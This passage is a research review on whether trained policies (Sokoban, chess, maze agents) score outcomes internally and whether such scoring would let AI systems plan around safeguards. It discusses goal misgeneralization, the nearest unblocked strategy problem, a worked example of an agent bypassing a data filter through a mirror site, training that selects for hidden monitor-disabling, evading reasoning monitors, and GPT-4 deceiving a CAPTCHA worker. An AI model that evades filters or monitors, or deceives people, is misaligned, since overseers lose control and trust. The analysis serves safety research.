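PlaNet, Ngo and colleagues' worked example of planning towards internal goals, does even worse. It couldn't learn Mountain Car at all. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), it learned to move a simulated arm to a target, but the standard version failed to adapt when the reward changed locally. The paper attributes this to interference and forgetting, because training on old experience reinforces the old reward, but without that experience the network forgets the rest of the task. PlaNet plans with a separate reward model by design, so failing this kind of test doesn't prove that an agent lacks an internal criterion.

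### Which outcome an agent follows

A devaluation test also requires knowing which outcome the agent values, and this may differ from the one its designers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one it was trained on.

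In their main example, the agent runs and jumps through a video-game level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Devaluing the coin would presumably have had little effect on the original agent. An experimenter might then have concluded that the agent was acting from habit, even if it was planning to reach the wall.

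The agent consists of an *actor* (its policy) and a *critic*, a value function that helps train the actor. The researchers compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without the coin. The critic gave a much higher value at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed this estimate should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it reached it. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

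The critic had therefore helped to train the actor, but the actor hadn't learned the critic's criterion. A policy could move right without representing any outcome, by always running right and jumping over obstacles. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization, and their formal definition of goal misgeneralization depends only on behaviour. A policy counts as goal-directed if its path is more likely under a mixture of agents pursuing various rewards than under a mixture of unoptimized policies.

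Another of their experiments is closer to devaluation. An agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It may have cached a high value for approaching keys, or keys may have become its goal. To find out which, researchers could train it in tiny levels where touching a key is penalized. If it scores outcomes by how many keys it gets, it should then stop heading for distant keys too.

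Training methods can make such substitutions less common. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained agents to limit their worst expected shortfall from the best possible reward, rather than to maximise average reward. These agents misgeneralized less often, but still did so sometimes.

### Redirecting a maze agent from inside

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of an agent from Langosco and colleagues' work. The agent had trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

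Using three distances, the researchers predicted whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One was the straight-line distance from the fork in the path to the cheese, which still mattered after they controlled for the number of steps. Straight-line distance ignores walls, so it should not affect a planner that only minimises steps. The network therefore seems to respond partly to how near the cheese looks.

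The researchers inspected one layer and found 11 channels, out of 128, that track the cheese's location. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, but it sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. They measured control as the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path to a chosen square. On 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 for an edit to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all 11. At 0.695 per step, the agent would complete a ten-step direct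 path only 2.6% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

These channels represent the cheese's location, although Mini and colleagues describe them as representing a goal. Editing them is therefore like moving the cheese. It is like making a rat believe that the food is behind a different door, which doesn't change how much the rat wants the food.

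Another of their experiments supports this distinction. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, and the agent often acted as if it couldn't see the cheese. Adding the vector a second time had no effect. If the vector encoded the cheese's value, we might expect adding it to make the cheese more attractive, unless the network was already responding as strongly as it could.

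### Goals in the input and criteria in the weights

Some agents receive their goal as part of the input, so their policy has the form $\pi(a|s,g)$, where $g$ might be a target on a Sokoban board or an instruction in a language model's prompt. Changing $g$ is easy and usually changes behaviour, but the change in behaviour is weak evidence for the fifth condition, because a network could cache a separate action value $Q(s,a,g)$ for every goal it trained on and switch between them. The criterion in the weights determines what the network does with $g$, such as whether it approaches a target or avoids it, and how far it will go for a larger reward.

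*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test of a goal given in the input. The researchers run GPT-OSS-20B in a grid, copy in activations from a run where the goal or the agent is in another place, and check whether the model's action changes. They use only cases where the model acts optimally in both runs and no action is optimal in both, so poor navigation can't explain the result. When they move the goal, the patch changes which square the model should reach, but not its tendency to approach whichever square that is.

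Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, changed something closer to the worth of an outcome. Their agent learns to reach a single goal without receiving any reward. Its critic learns a vector $\phi(s,a)$ for each action in each state and a vector $\psi(y)$ for each state $y$ that might follow. Under an assumption that the researchers justify from the training objective, $\phi(s,a)$ is the average of $\psi$ over the states that tend to follow. The score of an action is then

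$$\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g) = \sum_y p(y|s,a)\,\psi(y)^{\top}\psi(g)$$

where $p(y|s,a)$ is the discounted probability of being in $y$ later. This has the same form as $V = Mr$. The probabilities take the place of expected visits, and a state's similarity to the goal takes the place of its reward. The critic scores futures without simulating them.

The researchers gave the states in a patch of one room the same vector as the goal. The agent was strongly attracted to the patch and often detoured through it, even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave every state in a room the negative of the goal's vector, the agent avoided that room and found other routes to the goal.

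These edits change what a future state is worth, as devaluation requires, but they probably aren't a devaluation test. In the continuous mazes Bastankhah and colleagues used here, the actor is a separate network that learns from the critic. The edits seem to have been in place while the actor was learning, so it may have formed a new habit of avoiding the room. The designers also built in the comparison with the goal, whereas Leela and the Sokoban network would have had to learn one.

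### Two proposed tests for the Sokoban and chess networks

The experiments on these two networks mostly changed the routes to outcomes, not the value of the outcomes. Bush and colleagues added walls to Sokoban levels, and Jenner and colleagues altered chess positions to spoil a winning line. This resembles swapping the corridors, but the change appears in the network's input, so a policy with cached responses to enough boards could also react to it.

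Most of the edits inside the networks also targeted planned moves. Sandmann and colleagues came closest to changing a criterion when they steered Leela away from cautious play, but that edit may simply have made the network favour forceful moves.

The next two experiments are proposals based on van Seijen and colleagues' design. In the first, researchers train a Sokoban network on levels with one box and two targets, a red one worth 4 and a blue one worth 2. The level ends when the box reaches either target. The researchers then cut the red target's reward to 1 and train the network briefly on levels where the box is one push from each target. They then turn learning off and test the network on levels where both targets are eight pushes away. A network that compares routes by what their targets are worth should push the box towards blue from the start, while one with cached routes should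 set off towards red.

The Sokoban network applies the same weights at every square, so the brief training might stop it from detecting red targets. To check this, the researchers would wall off the blue target. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and a straight route, pushing a box eight squares to red still earns $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, so a network that still detects red but values it less should push the box there. A second copy should get the same brief training with the reward unchanged, to show how much the extra training alone affects the routes.

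The same design could test whether the Sokoban network's path channels account for the step penalty, which seems to be missing from them. With the original rewards, a red target 10 pushes away is worth 3 after penalties, and a blue one 3 pushes away is worth 1.7. Raising the penalty to 0.5 per step changes these values to −1 and 0.5. A network that scores routes by total reward should switch from red to blue, whereas one that always fills in the shortest path should choose blue both times.

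For chess, the researchers propose changing the value of stalemate, in which the player to move isn't in check but has no legal move. Stalemate is normally a draw. They would make it a win for the player who forces it and briefly train Leela's policy on positions where one move gives stalemate. They would then test it, without further training, on positions where one line leads to stalemate in three moves, counting both sides' moves, and another keeps a small advantage. If Leela scores lines by where they end, the first move of the stalemate line should immediately become more likely. If it only recognises patterns or recalls continuations, the training should mainly affect the last move of that line.

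The training might also teach Leela a general preference for restricting the opponent's king, so the test positions should include stalemate lines whose first move gives the king more freedom. The researchers would also use Jenner and colleagues' probe to select positions where Leela already represents the third move. Otherwise, Leela might ignore the stalemate because its policy never goes there, just as the successor representation ignores the side room. A copy trained on the same positions with stalemate still scored as a draw would show how much the extra training changes by itself. If only the copy trained with the new rule prefers the stalemate line, and overwriting the third move's square removes that preference, the result would be hard to explain unless that copy scores where the line ends.

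## Whether scored look-ahead would let a policy plan around safeguards

A policy that passed tests like these would choose its actions by where they lead, even after the routes or the rewards changed. In a game, that is just good play. The worry for AI safety is that such a policy would also plan its way around a *safeguard*, meaning a restriction, monitor or means of correction that limits what an AI system does. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

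1. A system has to score outcomes to be competent at tasks that take many steps.
2. Training can put this scoring inside a policy, whether or not anyone intended it.
3. A system that chooses by scoring outcomes treats a safeguard as one more obstacle.
4. Blocking the system's best route therefore makes it take the next best one, which may defeat the safeguard's purpose.

Ngo and colleagues defend the first premise, and Hubinger and colleagues defend the second. The rest of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, whom Ngo and colleagues credit with the *nearest unblocked strategy problem*.

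### Why a scorer would find the next best route

Ngo and colleagues argue that planning is often an efficient way to use limited data, and is especially important when early choices affect much later ones. Trained responses become less reliable as tasks get longer, because a policy soon meets situations its training never covered. With four actions available at each step, there are about a million possible ten-step sequences and a trillion twenty-step ones. Ngo and colleagues expect developers to build networks flexible enough to plan, and training to push those networks towards internal goals. Their argument requires only that such goals become much more common, not that today's networks already have them.

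Hubinger and colleagues call the danger in the second premise *unintended optimization*. A trained system could run a powerful search that its programmers never planned, and the search could lead it to extreme actions outside its intended scope. They cite TreeQN, a network that runs a tree search over internal states to compute its action values. Its designers built the search in, but Hubinger and colleagues think a flexible enough network could learn a similar one, though they say the conditions under which this happens are very poorly understood. After training, such a system (a mesa-optimizer) chooses according to its own objective and no longer according to the reward. A penalty for tampering with a monitor would then restrain it only if training had built that penalty into its objective.

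Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates the last two steps with an AI that maximises human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a 100-unit penalty for that. The AI then plans to give them cocaine instead, and later to invent a drug that isn't on the prohibited list. After further penalties, it plans to have a separate machine administer the heroin, then to pay people to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary use.

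Write $U_i$ for the AI's criterion in round $i$, $P_i$ for the penalty the programmers then add, and $\Omega_{i+1}$ for the plans the AI can think of in the next round. Its next plan is

$$X_{i+1} = \arg\max_{x\in\Omega_{i+1}}\bigl[\,U_i(x) - P_i(x)\,\bigr]$$

Plans similar to the penalised one tend to produce the same result for the same reason, so they keep their high scores. The highest-scoring plan is therefore often one that the penalty just fails to cover. As the AI becomes more capable, it has more plans to choose from, which is why each penalty seems to work for a while. In the story, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage after the last penalty, and the programmers see nothing wrong until it is too capable for them to correct.

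The prediction that an AI will replace a blocked plan with a similar one depends on three conditions. The AI must choose by consequences, or run some other search in which whatever favoured the blocked plan can also favour a similar one. The domain must be too complex for anyone to list all the relevant alternatives. And the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because it has only nine squares, so a ban on the centre leaves no substitute that the programmers could overlook. Chess fails the third because programmers can define a win exactly. Arbital cites people who respond to a new law by doing the most similar thing that is still technically legal as evidence that the problem arises in practice.

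Paul, a commenter on the page, agreed that such an AI would fail, but doubted that anyone would build one, because maximising a bad objective with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed". The reply suggested that their real disagreement might be about whether advanced systems will be consequentialists, or will maximise anything over a rich set of options. If so, they disagree about the first two premises.

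Ngo and colleagues extend the problem to restraints that a policy learns. Suppose a policy has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible, and can generate many new strategies for doing so. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, it will probably count some of those strategies as honest when we would consider them dishonest.

The risk that a policy chooses a dishonest strategy grows with the number of strategies it considers. Suppose its concept of honesty wrongly accepts 1% of dishonest strategies, and its errors are independent. If 10 dishonest strategies would earn more than the best honest one, the chance that the policy accepts at least one of them is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. With 100 such strategies the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is 99%. In that last case, a policy that maximises profit among the strategies it accepts would almost certainly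 choose a dishonest one, even though its concept of honesty rejects 99% of dishonest strategies.

### What a scorer needs before it can evade a safeguard

To plan around a safeguard, a system that scores outcomes also needs a model of the safeguard, a wide enough set of options, and a criterion that gives the safeguard no weight or too little.

Suppose an AI agent needs a dataset. Downloading it from the original site is worth 10 to the agent, copying it from a mirror site is worth 9, and asking an administrator for it is worth 6 because that takes longer. The company then installs a filter to stop the agent from using outside data without permission. The filter blocks the original site, so that option is now worth 0, but it doesn't block the mirror.

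| Agent | Original site | Mirror | Administrator | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has all three requirements | 0 | 9 | 6 | Mirror |
| Has no model of the filter | 10 | 9 | 6 | Original site, which fails |
| Doesn't know about the mirror | 0 | – | 6 | Administrator |
| Subtracts 4 for bypassing the filter | 0 | 5 | 6 | Administrator |

The agent's lack of a model of the safeguard protects the company only briefly. After the download fails, an agent that learns from the failure lowers the original site's score and tries the mirror. A model of the safeguard matters more when the first failed attempt raises an alarm, because the agent then has to predict what the monitor will catch. Ngo and colleagues call the relevant knowledge *situational awareness*, which includes knowing what behaviour human supervisors are looking for. A 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of their test questions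 on topics such as its own architecture and training. To plan around a safeguard, an agent also has to use such knowledge when it chooses what to do.

The last row shows that a criterion can give a safeguard some weight and still lead to evasion. The agent asks the administrator only because the penalty of 4 is larger than the gap of 3 between the mirror and asking. If the administrator goes on holiday and the value of asking falls to 4, the agent will use the mirror, which scores 5 after the penalty. A strict rule against bypassing the filter would avoid this trade-off, but the agent would still have to recognise that using the mirror counts as a bypass, which raises the same problem as the learned concept of honesty.

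### When training does the searching

A policy could also acquire an evasive strategy without planning one. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes a scenario in which an AI sometimes hides flaws in its work by disabling monitoring systems. The developers catch some of this and give it negative reward. Training then selects for an AI that better avoids whatever the developers could catch. Each round produces a more patient or less detectable version of the same strategy, until the developers no longer see any misbehaviour.

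The AI in that scenario has drives such as reward and approval, but the selection doesn't depend on those drives. Training reinforces variations of a behaviour that earn reward without a penalty, so a policy made entirely of habits could end up with an evasive one. Showing that a policy doesn't score outcomes would therefore not rule out evasion.

If a policy evades safeguards only out of habit, that habit fits the safeguards that were present during training and should often fail against a monitor that works differently. A policy that scores future outcomes against a goal could work out a way around an unfamiliar monitor the first time it encountered one. So whether a policy scores outcomes matters most for safeguards that developers add after training.

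### Values that shape which plans come up

Alex Turner accepts that advanced agents will plan but rejects the usual picture of how they do it. Turner (2022), in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, contrasts two children whose mother wants them to take school seriously. The first cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard, while the second cares about working hard. As the first child gets smarter, he has a growing incentive to find plans that fool his mother, and Turner expects problems with him that include the nearest unblocked strategy. The second child has no such incentive, because a plan that only looks like hard work is of no use to him.

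An agent like the first child tries to find the plans that some evaluation procedure, or *grader*, rates highest. Turner thinks this design is hopeless, because the grader would have to correctly rate every plan the agent could imagine. The underlying problem is the *optimizer's curse*. Anyone who picks the highest-rated of several options tends to pick one they have overrated, and the effect grows with the number of options. If the options are equally good and the rating errors follow a normal distribution, the highest-rated of three is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest-rated of a thousand by 3.2. The curse does little harm in Turner's example of choosing between three research projects. But a search through every possible plan would also reach plans that manipulate the grader, and the errors in rating those could be far larger than these.

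In Turner's alternative, values are influences on decisions. A person's liking for candy might consist of a few thousand small rules, such as one that makes getting candy a subgoal when the person is hungry and candy is within reach. Deleting one rule wouldn't stop the person from valuing candy. Values also affect which plans the agent thinks about. An agent that values diamonds can predict that some lines of thought would trick it into accepting a plan that produces no diamonds, and it avoids them because they would lead to fewer diamonds.

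Turner's reply applies to the third premise. If an agent valued staying within the limits people set, that value would steer its planning away from evasion before it had worked out a way to evade them. The agent wouldn't need to score every conceivable loophole correctly, because it wouldn't be looking for loopholes. In the dataset example, it would think of asking the administrator and might never look for a mirror.

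But Turner's agent still evaluates outcomes. In his preliminary pseudocode, it starts with an empty plan, predicts the consequences, scores them by its value for diamonds, and accepts changes that increase the number of diamonds it expects. That meets at least the first four of the five conditions. If a filter blocked the agent's supply of materials, nothing in the procedure would stop the agent from accepting a plan that bypassed the filter, unless it also valued leaving the filter in place. Turner himself says a superintelligent agent would be fatal if it primarily valued something irrelevant, such as paperclips, and didn't care about people. So the dispute shifts to which values training produces.

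Critics doubt that training will reliably produce the right values. Suppose supervisors reward an agent whenever its monitor reports no violations. The agent could learn to value staying within its limits, or it could learn to value clean reports. In the second case, it would look for plans that keep the reports clean, including plans that deceive the monitor. Turner's point about self-deception wouldn't help, because an agent that values clean reports wouldn't be deceiving itself when it rated such a plan highly.

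Deleting one rule about candy leaves a weaker or patchier version of the same value, whereas valuing clean reports is a different value that happened to earn the same reward in training. Turner's argument works well for the first kind of imperfection but badly for the second. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to collect a coin is a simple example of the second kind, since it learned to run to the end of the level instead.

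Considering only a few plans doesn't make an agent safe. Some process has to generate those plans, and if training rewarded evasive ones, they could be among the first it produces. Turner makes a convincing case that an agent's values needn't be perfect, but his argument gives no reason to expect training to make an agent value safeguards.

### Amortized policies and narrow searches

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* raises a different objection to the second premise. It distinguishes *direct optimizers*, which search for a good option when they choose, from *amortized optimizers*, which use the reward only to update a policy or an action-value function during training. The classic direct optimizer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible sequence of actions and picks the one with the highest expected reward. Millidge thinks the two kinds of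 optimizer probably have different alignment properties, and that classical alignment work focuses on the difficulties of direct optimizers.

On this view, an amortized policy would have no search process for finding the next best route when a safeguard blocked its usual action. It would respond as it had learned to in similar situations, and it might repeat the blocked action or do something useless. The Sokoban agent that keeps pushing towards red after red has lost its value would be an example. Developers would still have to worry about bad habits the policy had learned.

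Millidge doesn't expect this protection to last. He argues that advanced AI will probably combine direct and amortized optimization, as humans do, because the combination is computationally efficient. AlphaZero already combines them when its search uses a trained policy. A follow-up post, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, treats the two as ends of a spectrum.

The Sokoban network makes it hard to sort systems by how they were trained. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which Millidge counts as amortized, yet it builds and compares routes while it plays. Ordinary policy training can evidently produce something that resembles a search, so a developer would have to examine the trained network to know which kind of system it is.

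In his post about the chess results, Jenner called them "only mildly useful for AI safety". He objects that the usual safety reasons for studying learned search apply to a general-purpose search with a compact objective, which could in principle be replaced to give the search a new goal. He doubts that Leela has such an objective, and expects any search it runs to be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics. Leela could also follow a single promising line and switch to a "safe" move if the line turned out badly, without ever comparing lines.

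Jenner is probably right about Leela. A search that works only on chess positions can't find a way around a monitor, because those positions don't include monitors. The objection is weaker for an agent trained to do tasks on computers. Such an agent routinely encounters permissions, filters and failed commands, so a narrow search full of computing heuristics could still cover many safeguards. The search also wouldn't need an objective that researchers could swap for another, since the agent in the dataset example only needs to score three ways of getting a file.

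A compact objective would matter more for how many kinds of safeguards an agent could plan around. An agent with one could apply the same criterion to a kind of safeguard it had never encountered, while an agent with heuristics for file permissions might be unable to get around a human supervisor who asks questions.

### What the chess and Sokoban networks do with obstacles

The game networks support a weaker version of the first premise. The chess policies choose strong moves in a single pass, and the Sokoban network plans long routes with something that barely counts as a score. So a system doesn't obviously need to score outcomes while it acts to be competent over many steps, although training used rewards or evaluations in each case. Scoring while acting does seem to help, since Leela plays far better with search than without it.

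The Sokoban network is the best available evidence for the second premise. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) present it as a mesa-optimizer in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the current version of their paper. That reading is generous, given how little the network's score measures, and even they say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal. Nobody has found a score attached to a future move in Leela.

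The Sokoban network also behaves as the argument's conclusion predicts, finding another route when a wall blocks the one it planned. This rerouting follows entirely from the network's fixed weights and doesn't require a measure of how good each outcome is. An agent that finds a way around an obstacle therefore doesn't necessarily choose its actions by evaluating their outcomes.

A wall in Sokoban is a poor model of a safeguard, though. The rules prevent crossing it, and any route around it is a legitimate solution. A safeguard's mechanism only partly achieves its purpose. The filter in the dataset example was meant to stop the agent from using outside data without permission, but it only blocked a list of sites. Sokoban has no equivalent of the mirror, because a plan that respects every wall can't violate the purpose of the walls. The game also has a small set of actions and an exact definition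 of success, so, like chess, it doesn't meet Arbital's conditions for the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Neither game could show the problem even if its network were a perfect evaluator.

The network might not reroute around an unfamiliar kind of barrier. It responds to walls because its training levels contained them. If a new barrier looked like open floor, the network would presumably plan straight through it and find another route only if the failed push changed its plan.

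Leela's caution is a better model of a learned restraint. In many of the forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, this learned habit keeps the network from playing a line that look-ahead supports, even though no outside program enforces the habit. This fits Turner's view that imperfect influences on a decision can be enough to determine it. It also suggests that developers might be able to train a restraint strong enough to keep a network from following a plan it has already found.

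The same experiments suggest that such a restraint could be fragile. Pushing the activations away from caution at a single layer restored the winning move in most of the forgotten puzzles, even if part of that effect came from a general preference for forceful moves. The push was the same in every position and required no retraining. Someone with access to a network's weights might be able to remove a safety restraint the same way.

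Leela can't make this edit to itself, but further training could have a similar effect. The search that supplies Leela's training targets strongly favors the winning sacrifices, so training on more of these positions should reduce its caution in them. Training would put the same pressure on a restraint on an AI agent wherever breaking it earned more reward. Leela's caution has survived because it usually helps win games, but a safeguard often has to hold even when it makes the agent less successful.

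### Comparing outcomes in writing

Nearly all the evidence from networks concerns a single pass, before the system produces any output. A language-model agent can run thousands of passes before it acts, and each can use the text that the earlier ones wrote. It can list several options, describe where each leads, and choose one by comparing the descriptions. A chess program gets better moves from Leela's value head by running it on the position after each legal move. Written reasoning can serve a similar purpose without a separate program, because the text stores the result for one option while the model considers the next.

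Limits on look-ahead within a pass therefore don't limit the whole agent. Luo and colleagues found that the models they tested often failed to act on a ranking that a probe could read before the models had written anything, but an agent could still write down a ranking and follow it. Okcu and colleagues found that a model's choices agreed better with the values inferred from its own moves after it had reasoned in writing.

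Ngo and colleagues describe early examples of planning in text. AutoGPT, a 2023 program, let users adapt a dialogue model such as GPT-4 to represent goals, form plans and act on them. An early version of GPT-4 also needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to block programs. The model reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was a robot, then told the person that it had a visual impairment. This was a plan around a safeguard, and the reasoning included a prediction of how a person would respond. But it is one anecdote, and the quoted reasoning doesn't compare alternatives.

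Written comparisons don't always cause the choice that follows them. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which the correct answer to every example in the prompt was "A". The models followed this pattern to wrong answers and gave plausible explanations that didn't mention it. An agent could likewise compare several plans in writing and then choose for some other reason. To test the fourth condition, researchers could change only the predicted outcome of one option in the text and check whether the choice changes accordingly. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning, but the sentence asserted that a particular move was correct, so it changed the conclusion and not a prediction.

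Reasoning in text has a safety advantage because people and other programs can read it. A monitor could stop an agent that writes about getting past a filter. But the monitor is also a safeguard that the agent could learn to get around. If developers penalise an agent for writing about evasion, training may remove the sentences without removing the evasion, through the same selection that favours less detectable misbehaviour in other settings. The agent might then compare outcomes in vaguer language, or in its activations, where current methods have trouble finding a score even in a chess network.

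In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluation organisation METR examined one of several 2026 incidents in which AI agents exceeded their restrictions. Such behaviour is not enough by itself to identify the mechanism behind it. An agent that gets past a filter may have compared routes, either in its written reasoning or within a single pass. Or it may have a habit of trying another command whenever one fails, which ordinary programming tasks would reward.
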